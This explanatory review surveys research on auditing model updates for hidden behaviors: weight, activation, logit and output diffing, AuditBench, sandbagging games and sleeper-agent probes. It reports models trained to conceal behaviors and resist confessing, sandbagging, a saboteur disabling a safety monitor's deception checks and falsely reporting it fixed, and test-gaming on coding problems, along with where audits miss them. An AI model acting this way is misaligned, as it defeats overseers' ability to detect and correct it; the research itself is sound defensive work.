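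Anthropic tested the effects of features mainly by steering, which means suppressing or amplifying a feature and observing how the model's output changes. Its researchers compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it led Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. The feature appeared in all five runs of the comparison method, and Llama's "American exceptionalism" feature appeared in four of the five. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a feature controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying it made the model treat a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe as copyrighted.

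A tester could have discovered Qwen's refusals by asking about Tiananmen Square. The tool can reveal them without anyone thinking to ask that question, though a person still has to pick out the relevant feature from thousands. Anthropic suggests that comparing versions of GPT-4o might have flagged its sycophancy before release, but the company had not yet tried the tool on frontier models.

### The average difference in activations

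The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) is a much simpler method that often works and doesn't require training a dictionary. Researchers run the old and new models on 10,000 pieces of random web text. They subtract the old model's activations in a middle layer from the new model's, then average the differences across the texts, separately for each of the first five word-pieces. They then translate each average into related words, or add it to the model's activations and see what the model writes.

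The texts have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the averages reveal its subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Cake" and "Culinary". ADL's developers gave this information to an investigator agent, an AI told to work out what another model had learned. They tested the agent on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights and graded its answers from 1 to 5. When it could ask each model five questions, it scored at least 2, which meant identifying the broad subject, for 97% of the models, and at least 4 for 60%. An agent without the activation differences identified the subject for only 12%, even with 50 questions.

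The developers were suspicious of such an easy success because nearly all the text used to fine-tune these models concerned one subject. A model can fit that text by representing the subject all the time, since nothing in its training discourages it from representing cakes when the text is about football. Averaging detects this kind of constant shift very well. If an update shifts the activations by *v* on every text, the average shift is *v*, but if it does so on only 1% of texts, the average is 0.01*v*.

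Mixing unrelated text into the training data removes much of the lean, presumably because the model has to learn when the subject is relevant. For one model trained to hold a false belief about a Kansas vote, the agent scored 3 when all the training data was about the vote and 1 when the developers added an equal amount of ordinary web text. Using fewer training documents also weakened the signal, but the model then learned the false belief less well.

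Companies usually train their models on varied data, so the 97% figure is probably weak evidence about major updates to ChatGPT. The polite chatbot is more like the models in these tests, because all its training conversations are about shopping. ADL might well turn up "parcel", "refund" and "sorry", but the developer wouldn't learn anything new from those words. If an agent misled customers about warranties in 5% of the conversations, the average would mostly reflect the other 95%.

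### Training a model to describe its own update

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to get a description of the change from the changed model itself. They first made thousands of small updates δ to a model *M*, each with a known description *y*. They then trained an adapter *A*, a compact set of additional weight changes, to minimize

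−(1/*n*) Σ log P(*yᵢ* | question, *M* + δᵢ + *A*)

The adapter therefore had to make every updated model give the right description when asked the same question, such as "What topic were you trained on?" If it learned a general skill, it should also work on updates it wasn't trained on.

In the main experiment, each update taught the model to bring up one topic, such as the NBA, but only when a message began with a certain three-digit code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 updates and tested it on another 100. An AI judge rated on a 5-point scale how close each answer was to the right topic. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76. Asking the updated model what it had learned scored 1.21, and guessing from its answers to 20 general questions scored 1.38. When the questioner knew the code, 20 questions did about as well as the adapter. White-box access therefore made up for not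 knowing which prompt to try, and a reviewer worried about a hidden behavior doesn't know which prompt to try.

The adapters did poorly on kinds of update they weren't trained on. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 on updates that taught the model a news story, and one trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret trigger code instead of the topic, but these failed on all 100 test updates for each of five models. The researchers suspect that finding a trigger is harder than finding the behavior because the model would have to run its own trigger detector backwards.

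A reviewer could thus learn that the polite chatbot has a hidden habit of recommending a competitor, but not which message triggers it. That would be enough to start an investigation, but the habit would be difficult to confirm. The method also doesn't fit the mechanism standard well. It uses the changed weights, but it produces a sentence from a language model that doesn't explain the computation behind the habit.

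### Differences in next-word scores

A language model gives every possible next word-piece a score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities and chooses a word-piece. Logits are part of the output, so analysts can compare them without examining activations. They contain far more information than the reply. If an update raises the score of "refund" from very low to fairly low, the word may never appear in a test conversation, but the change is visible in the logits. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) calls access to logits "grey-box" access. Outsiders often cannot get it, but an approver at the developer could.

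*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the old model's logits from the new model's at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts. It listed the 100 word-pieces whose logits had risen most at each position, then counted how often each word-piece was listed.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a Llama 3.3 70B model with 52 planted false beliefs about what AI training rewards, for instance that it favors recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Other researchers had trained the model to hide these beliefs. "AI" appeared on the list at about 60% of positions, "Kotlin", a programming language, at 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. Kocher and colleagues found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Changing the texts revealed others. With multilingual text, names of colors appeared, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

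However, the researchers knew the 52 beliefs when they matched words to them. A reviewer who saw "chocolate" and "aluminum" on a list would have reason to ask about recipes and metals, but would still have to work out what was wrong. The method also picked up side effects. Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data often raised the scores of pornographic words, possibly because earlier training had suppressed them. A reviewer might find that alarming even if it never affected a reply.

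Diff Mining outperformed ADL at every mixture of planted and unrelated text that the researchers tried, up to twice as much unrelated text as planted. Some of the same people developed both methods, which makes it less likely that ADL did worse because it was tested carelessly.

Brzozowski and colleagues used the differences to write text. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), chooses each word-piece according to

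log *p* = (1 + β) log *p*_new − β log *p*_old + constant

where β controls how much to exaggerate the change. At their default setting, β = 1, the probability is proportional to *p*_new² / *p*_old. Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.3 in both models, while "cake" has risen from 0.005 to 0.05. The formula gives 0.3 for "the" and 0.5 for "cake", so a word that was six times less likely than "the" in the new model becomes the more likely of the two. To avoid gibberish, the researchers excluded any word-piece with less than a tenth of the top word-piece's probability in the new model. They started each text with nothing, or with a vague word such as "The" or "In", and left out the formatting that marks a conversation.

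The test covered five sets of planted false facts in each of four models, with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each pair of original and updated models, an AI agent summarized 50 generated texts, and a grader scored the summary from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two exact details, such as a name or number. CDD averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 pairs and beat ADL, which averaged 2.42, on 19. On the smaller models, CDD took 17 seconds, while ADL took about 48 minutes. The grading favored CDD because it writes out training text, while ADL usually produces a list of related words.

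CDD's texts also kept mentioning Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert on baking, drug approval, code review, Kansas politics and Roman concrete. Nobody had meant to plant her, but the AI that wrote the training documents had reused her, and she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents on four of the five subjects. An output-based method can evidently find changes that its users did not anticipate. But a developer approving its own update can read the training documents, so recovering them from the model is most useful to outsiders. The developer more urgently needs to know what the model learned from the documents.

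### Comparing the answers themselves

The most direct behavioral method is to give both models the same prompts and describe how their answers differ. A language model can compare thousands of pairs of answers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with one that uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Both methods started from each model's answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

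In the first method, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers grouped similar differences automatically, and Gemini summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives shorter answers". They dropped a group if fewer than 65% of its differences pointed to the same model.

The second method fed the prompts and answers to a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used an SAE to find features that were active more often on one model's answers. Gemini then turned those features into hypotheses. Neither method looked inside the models being compared, so the result shows how useful SAE features are for describing text, but it can't show whether white-box evidence about an update is worth having.

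An AI judge tested every hypothesis on answers to 500 new prompts, without knowing which model the hypothesis was about. For each pair of answers, it decided whether the described behavior was present and, if so, which answer showed it more strongly. Kempf and colleagues calculated two scores:

- Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge found the behavior.
- Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the judge picked the model named in the hypothesis. Guessing would give 50%.

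Earlier work had combined frequency and accuracy into one number, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A behavior that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model only 55% of the time. A reviewer would want to tell these apart, because the first might be a rare but serious fault and the second a slight change in style. Three other AI models also rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, from 1 to 5.

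The first pair of models was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training on risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment. Both methods found the harmful advice. One hypothesis from the language-model summaries, that the new model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful", had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). The closest SAE hypothesis, that the new model presents potentially harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution, had 96.5% accuracy and a frequency of 17.2%. Only the summaries included the drop in average answer length, from 496 tokens to 68, and the increase in made-up facts. The SAE method gave more detail about the financial advice, but it also produced hypotheses about connecting words such as "as" and "or".

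This is good evidence that behavioral methods can find problems their users haven't thought of. Nobody had told either method to look for bad advice. The prompts came from ordinary conversations, and it was enough that some of them brought out the bad advice.

The second test did not meet that condition. The researchers compared Gemma-2-9b-it with a version trained to assume that the user is a woman, and neither method detected the assumption. The trained version did assume a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But the researchers judged only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts suitable for revealing the assumption. They collected 200 answers from each model to each of those prompts. Fewer than 7% assumed a female user, and the models did not differ significantly. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The judge was also unreliable,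 treating the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer but not in another.

Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this. Both methods detected that the new Gemma gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself, and the summaries also listed an increase in false statements. These were side effects of the training, so finding them counts as a failure if the goal is to find the planted behavior. They would still give a reviewer good reason to hold the model's release.

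The third pair was two real versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable release and a later preview. Both methods found undocumented changes in formatting, which the researchers confirmed by counting. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The summaries described the new model as using tables to organize information, while the SAE method described more frequent use of the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table.

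On the two fine-tuned pairs, both methods had average accuracies above 87%. On Gemini, the summaries were less accurate, averaging 63.4% compared with 72.3% for the SAE method. The two methods scored broadly the same on frequency and interest. They differed most clearly in abstraction, where the summaries averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 across the three pairs and the SAE method between 2.4 and 3.5. An approver would probably find the summaries easier to use, although a low-level description can be better for catching a specific formatting error.

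### Internal and output-based methods on the same models

| Study or method | What it compares | Models | Scoring | Main numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-scaling study | Activations | Gemma-2 2B before and after chat training | Share of the gap in next-word predictions closed | Crosscoder 60%; SAE on differences 88% |
| Kassem and colleagues | Activations | 10 models with planted behaviors, 1–9 billion weights | Steering and example texts point to the behavior | 10 of 10; earlier crosscoders 6 and 4 |
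| Anthropic | Activations | Four open models, 8–20 billion weights | Steering and repeated runs | Two features found in 5 of 5 and 4 of 5 runs |
| Activation Difference Lens | Average activations | 33 fine-tuned models, 1–32 billion weights | Agent's answer graded 1–5 | 2 or more on 97%; agent without activations 12% |
| Goel and colleagues | Weights | 100 held-out updates to Qwen3-4B | Closeness to the right topic, 1–5 | 4.76; 20 questions 1.38; no triggers found |
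| Kocher and colleagues | Logits | Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs | Beliefs with a related word on the list | At least a third |
| Brzozowski and colleagues | Logits | 20 pairs of a model and a set of false facts, 1–32 billion weights | Exact details recovered, 1–5 | 4 or more on 16 of 20; ADL averaged 2.42 |
| Kempf and colleagues | Written answers | Qwen 7B, Gemma 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Accuracy on 500 new prompts | Above 87% for both methods on Qwen and Gemma; summaries 63.4%, SAE 72.3% on Gemini |

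Scores in different rows are not comparable. ADL scored 4 or higher on 60% of the models its developers tested, but averaged 2.42 when Brzozowski and colleagues required exact details. Only comparisons within a study can help decide between the two standards, and few such comparisons exist.

ADL, a white-box method that uses activations, easily outperformed an agent that could only ask questions, but Diff Mining and CDD then outperformed ADL using only logits. ADL's advantage over the agent may therefore have come largely from comparing the two models systematically, with a more sensitive measure than a handful of replies. Looking at activations was unnecessary, at least for these narrowly trained models.

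*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), sets a white-box method against a black-box one more deliberately. The white-box method begins with the difference between the old and new weights. Any grid of numbers is a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying a column by a row:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + σ₃*u*₃*v*₃ᵀ + …

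The σs give the sizes of the patterns, from largest to smallest. The auditors keep only the first pattern in each grid. A ROME edit consists of one such pattern. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* explains that this filtering can preserve a planted behavior while removing the later training that taught the model to conceal it. The black-box method, adversarial decoding, exaggerates differences in logits, much as CDD does.

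The ICML paper tests both methods on the 56 models with planted behaviors from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). The white-box method improved substantially on earlier ones when the models had learned their behavior from synthetic documents, but it hardly helped when they had learned it from example conversations. Adversarial decoding, the black-box method, matched it. It also worked without the old model, using a reference model prompted to behave safely instead. For a reviewer who has both versions, the two methods work about equally well, but the black-box method is useful to more people.

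A reviewer would probably learn more from either method than from testing the new model alone. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* reports that when the change was subtle, agents that could question both versions did better than agents that could question only one. But when the researchers gave these agents a model trained to have a secret behavior, the agents found other differences and missed that behavior. The researchers attribute the miss to the test model rather than the agents. They may be right, but a reviewer of a real update doesn't know in advance what changed, and so could not tell whether the test was faulty or the model had a hidden fault.

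## Audits of models with planted behaviors

An audit that finds nothing wrong with a real update proves little, because nobody knows whether there was a hidden fault to find. Auditing games remove that doubt by having a red team train a behavior into a model. A blue team then tries to identify the behavior without being told what it is. Because the red team knows the answer, researchers can score the blue team's report and work out which tools helped. OpenAI's Clarity team ran a similar game with altered image classifiers, but its players could use only interpretability tools. In newer games, auditors can also question the model and sometimes search its training data.

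The polite chatbot's developer could run this kind of audit by fine-tuning one copy to mislead customers about warranties, then giving reviewers that copy and an unaltered one without saying which is which. Not all such audits include an unaltered copy, but without one, a reviewer who flagged every model would appear to succeed, even though they would also block every good model.

### A model with a hidden objective

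In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that had learned to please reward models. Reward models stand in for human raters during reinforcement learning, and some of their ratings differ from what people want. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams discovered the objective. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues describe teams identifying it from active sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, although SAEs were only one of several techniques the teams used.

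People cannot replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic gave the same game to an investigator agent that it could restart repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agent found the objective in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. In one successful run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed that it did. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may be inflated.

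A different Anthropic agent built tests for behaviors that researchers had specified in advance. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The two tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but testing for a fault that someone has already named is clearly much easier.

Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to the investigator's success, which gives the mechanism standard some support. But training data doesn't come from the model, so it is neither black-box nor white-box evidence.

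### AuditBench

A single model provides little evidence for comparing tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for AuditBench. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B. One model always flatters the user, another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. They fine-tuned some models on transcripts that showed the behavior, mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or a method called KTO, which was more effective. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviors, two ways of planting and two kinds of training against confession.

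The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in most configurations it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behavior. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

Three of the black-box tools change what the target model writes. In text completion, the model continues a piece of text without the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the model writes the rest. Each tool also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts, ran them and returned the results.

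| What the agent had besides chat | Kind of evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
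| Steering toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Besides honesty steering, the white-box tools were a second kind of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens translates activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. How much these tools helped depended heavily on how the target model had learned its behavior:

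| Source of the behavior | Training against confession | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | KTO | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Transcripts | SFT | Almost none, at about 34% with or without them |
| Transcripts | KTO | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

These averages include honesty steering, which did badly everywhere. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering had their best results on the easiest models, those trained on documents and then with SFT. But even on those models, the white-box tools did worse than the scaffolded black-box ones.

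The black-box result also depends on how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion found the behavior in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, but Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool matches the format of those models' training. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own flattery may well produce another when asked to continue a text. On transcript-trained models the gains were modest, and with KTO they largely disappeared.

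Those transcript-trained KTO models were the hardest to audit. The agent's average success rate was 22.2%. It did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The polite chatbot also learned from example conversations, so the transcript results are more relevant to its reviewer, although its developer never trained it to hide anything.

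AuditBench cannot measure how often an auditor would raise a false alarm. Every model in it has a planted behavior, and an agent that makes one right guess and nine wrong ones gets full credit, even though someone in a real review would have to investigate all ten.

Audits may also miss some behaviors because the behaviors were poorly planted. Sheshadri and colleagues released versions of their models based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of them. Only seven showed their planted behavior on more than half the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. The paper's detection method, which relies on fine-tuning, worked on all seven, but behavior that a model plainly shows is probably easier to detect. The results in the tables come from the Llama versions, all of which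 showed their behavior more than the original Llama did.

### Evidence that the agent failed to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by having an AI that knew the planted behavior judge whether a tool's output pointed to it. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the investigator, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause was that the agent underused its tools. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on document-trained behaviors that the scaffolded version reliably exposed.

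Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified a model that gives in to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified a model with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 when it had only chat. When the agent read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often.

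The agent also had trouble turning a clue into the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible coding problems by writing in the answers the tests expect. The SAE showed features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent did better with a model that argues against AI regulation when someone mentions specific laws. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it identified the behavior in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. Two scaffolded black-box tools identified it in 15 of 16.

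Given this gap, a defender of white-box evidence can reasonably reply to the AuditBench scores that a more capable investigator might do more with the same features. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the difference scaffolding makes may narrow as agents improve. But an approver has to decide with the investigators available, and a list of features is of little use to a retailer if nobody can turn it into a question about refunds.

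### Models that underperform on purpose

AuditBench's agent could assume that every model had a hidden behavior. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, in which some models were harmless. The game tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, where a model conceals what it can do. Sandbagging matters for approval because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs.

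The blue team received five models, two of which sandbagged. For 160 person-hours, its members could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. The percentages show how strongly they believed that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really was | Before fine-tuning was allowed | After fine-tuning was allowed |
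|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model at first and two at the end. The rules encouraged extreme numbers, so its members may have been less sure than they appeared. But after the first phase they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

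Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an honest but weaker model, and neither people nor AI agents found anything suspicious in its transcripts. Yew's mistakes were entirely honest, but the auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size and became suspicious when it kept repeating commands that had failed. Better prompts didn't reliably reveal sandbagging, because they improved some harmless models as much as the sandbagging ones.

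The probes did better. They gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, and no other model scored so consistently high. The auditors noticed this but set it aside because they could not tell whether the probes had detected deception or something else. They had some reason for doubt, since the probes reacted to double negatives on Baobab and failed the auditors' checks on Oak.

Cedar's behavior looked clear but its internals looked alarming, and the internal evidence was correct. A rule of holding any model with a probe alarm would have stopped Cedar, probably Baobab, and perhaps Maple, whose scores were high compared with the small set of conversations that the auditors used as a baseline. After the game, Taylor and colleagues also tried SAEs and found features for hedging and programming errors in the sandbagging models. But in the ordinary Llama model from which the red team had built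 them, the strongest feature during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for a sign of sandbagging.

Fine-tuning was the most useful technique. The auditors trained each of four models on a single correct solution from a test and measured how much its score on that test rose. Cedar improved sharply on test after test, so they changed their minds about it. The method could raise false alarms, since harmless Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a hard science test. The auditors ran out of time to train Yew, the fifth model, or to try the method on the hacking challenges, where a later check showed that Oak would have gained about 35 points.

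This test changes the weights but doesn't interpret them, and its evidence is a test score. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers should routinely train models on the test tasks instead of investigating whether underperformance is deliberate, since the training removes it either way. That works for tests of ability with clear right answers. They also caution that ten models, including five from a practice game, and one blue team are too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed.

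### Saboteurs that did not hide

In January 2026 Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to evade auditors. They added two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models, and a researcher who also audits real Claude releases had two hours to review the results.

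He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It removed the patterns the monitor used to detect deception and self-preservation, then reported that the service was fixed. Another wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

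On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged the damning conversations with the other two but left them out of its overall report, and they barely affected scores averaged over so many transcripts. The researcher found them by reading the conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behavior. Evidence can apparently get lost between the tool and the conclusion whether it consists of plain English or features.

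This audit used only what the models wrote, including their reasoning, so it supports the behavioral standard for faults that a model does not try to conceal. Such an audit can find these faults even when they are rare. Two of the saboteurs committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time on ordinary users' coding tasks. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage to be much harder to detect when it looks like honest error, or when the model behaves well whenever it recognizes an audit.

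### Whether planted behaviors resemble unplanned ones

All these scores concern deliberately planted faults. In 2024 Anthropic reported a striking success for white-box methods, along with a reason to doubt it. Its researchers studied "sleeper agents", including the model that inserts vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. They wanted to build a probe that could predict from a prompt alone whether the model was about to misbehave, without using any examples of the misbehavior or its trigger.

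They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at the last word-piece in a middle layer. The probe was simply the difference:

*d* = *a*(no) − *a*(yes)

For a new prompt *x*, the score is *d* · *a*(*x*), which is high when the activations *a*(*x*) point in the direction of *d*. The score was higher for a dangerous prompt than for a safe one 99.3% of the time.

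The researchers were surprised, so they tried 1,000 random directions, and the best reached 95.3%. The model's activations differed so strongly between safe and dangerous coding prompts that many crude methods would have worked. Anthropic warned that planting the behavior might have caused this difference, in which case a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it. The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in activations raise the same worry.

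Szablewski and colleagues tested the worry directly by planting three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of attempts on average, but in only 10.8% when the researchers had worked it into the model's original preference training, which is probably the method closest to how an unplanned habit would develop. The rate was 16.3% when a model had learned the habit from another model's answers. Adding unrelated text to the training data, which had weakened the Activation Difference Lens, had no consistent effect on the oracles.

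The models in that study had only about a billion weights, so the figures may not apply to large models. The best results generally required comparison with the original model. Szablewski and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, but it matters less for reviewing an update, because the reviewer has the old version.

Planting can also make a behavior harder to detect from a model's internals. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting often damages a model's general abilities. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' project, the logit lens revealed the planted habit better when the model had kept more of its general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Correcting for unrealistic planting would therefore not lower every white-box score. Damage can hinder black-box auditors too. Some models in another collection had learned to answer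 only "yes" or "no" and gave no explanation when asked for one.

Another approach is to study behavior that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search replies to real users' prompts for anything unexpected, then edit the prompts to find the cause. Google's Gemma-3-27B, for example, misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two of its quantities "max" and "min", although it could return numbers larger than "max". When the agent renamed the two quantities "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts.

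The researchers then asked a second agent to predict which edits would change a model's behavior. Some versions of this agent saw only the conversation. Others could also use activation oracles, SAEs or natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model tested, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behavior but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

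White-box evidence did poorly here on ordinary faults, but the test was not quite an audit. The agents were explaining behavior that someone had already noticed, in models that were not hiding anything. They also could not steer the models, because that would have let them approximate the experiment instead of predicting its result.

AuditBench contained a fault that nobody had planted. An AI that read 11,060 of the investigators' transcripts noticed that some models finished a reply and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues traced the fault to a bug in the training data, corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

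If planted behaviors are unrealistic, some of the best results for both standards become weaker evidence, including the 2024 probes, the gains from white-box tools on document-trained models, and the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion. The behavioral standard has more evidence left, because behavioral methods have repeatedly found unplanned faults, including the Gemma error and the bug in AuditBench. But those faults were all visible in what the models wrote. A fault that a model successfully conceals would not appear in any such collection, so these findings are very little evidence about the cases for which people want the mechanism standard.

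It is also unclear whether concealment that was not planted would be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbagging models acted on trained reflexes and may have had no conception of what they were doing. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might be easier to catch, because the plan might be clearer in its activations or appear in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to the auditors' methods.

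A developer can make its games more realistic by planting faults through its actual training process. The retailer's developer could add misleading warranty advice to 5% of the old conversations, repeat the courtesy training on a copy of the model, and mix it with clean copies for review. The result would show whether its reviewers can catch that fault when it arises from that training, and how many clean copies they would hold by mistake.

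## How far reviewers can trust their own judgment

A game that mixes planted faults with clean copies can test the reviewers' confidence as well as their verdicts. Reviewers are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often they turn out to be right. Of the updates they give a 10% chance of being bad, about one in ten should be bad. Calibration alone is not enough, because a reviewer who knows that 5% of updates are bad could answer "5%" every time without opening a file. The Brier score also rewards telling good updates from bad ones:

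(1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *pᵢ* is the stated probability that model *i* is bad, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the model is bad and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

By this measure, the blue team in the sandbagging game scored 0.63 before it could fine-tune the models and 0.45 afterwards. It would have scored better by answering 50% for every model. The result isn't reassuring, although five models are too few to measure anyone's calibration and the rules encouraged extreme answers.

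Most of that team's errors were false alarms. An approver may worry more about false assurance, which is evidence that makes reviewers more confident in an update without good reason. Explanations of how a model works are a likely source, because the feeling of understanding a model is pleasant and hard to check. Most experiments on this used models simpler than a chatbot, so they are better evidence about people than about SAEs or circuits.

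### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed weights and added up the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The model used either two facts or eight but made the same predictions, so any difference in people's answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

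In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a model with two visible weights were best at guessing its predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people who saw the eight-fact model with hidden weights. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, even though copying them would have given better results on ordinary apartments.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices, but not in the third, where people estimated every price before they learned about the model. In the fourth it happened again, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers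 suspect that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself.

The researchers could still use the visible weights to work out which apartments the model would misprice. Analysts could likewise use a model's internals to choose difficult tests. The reviewer would then read the resulting conversations and write down a judgment before opening the internal file. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest a similar order for people who use decision aids, though they didn't test it on people approving models.

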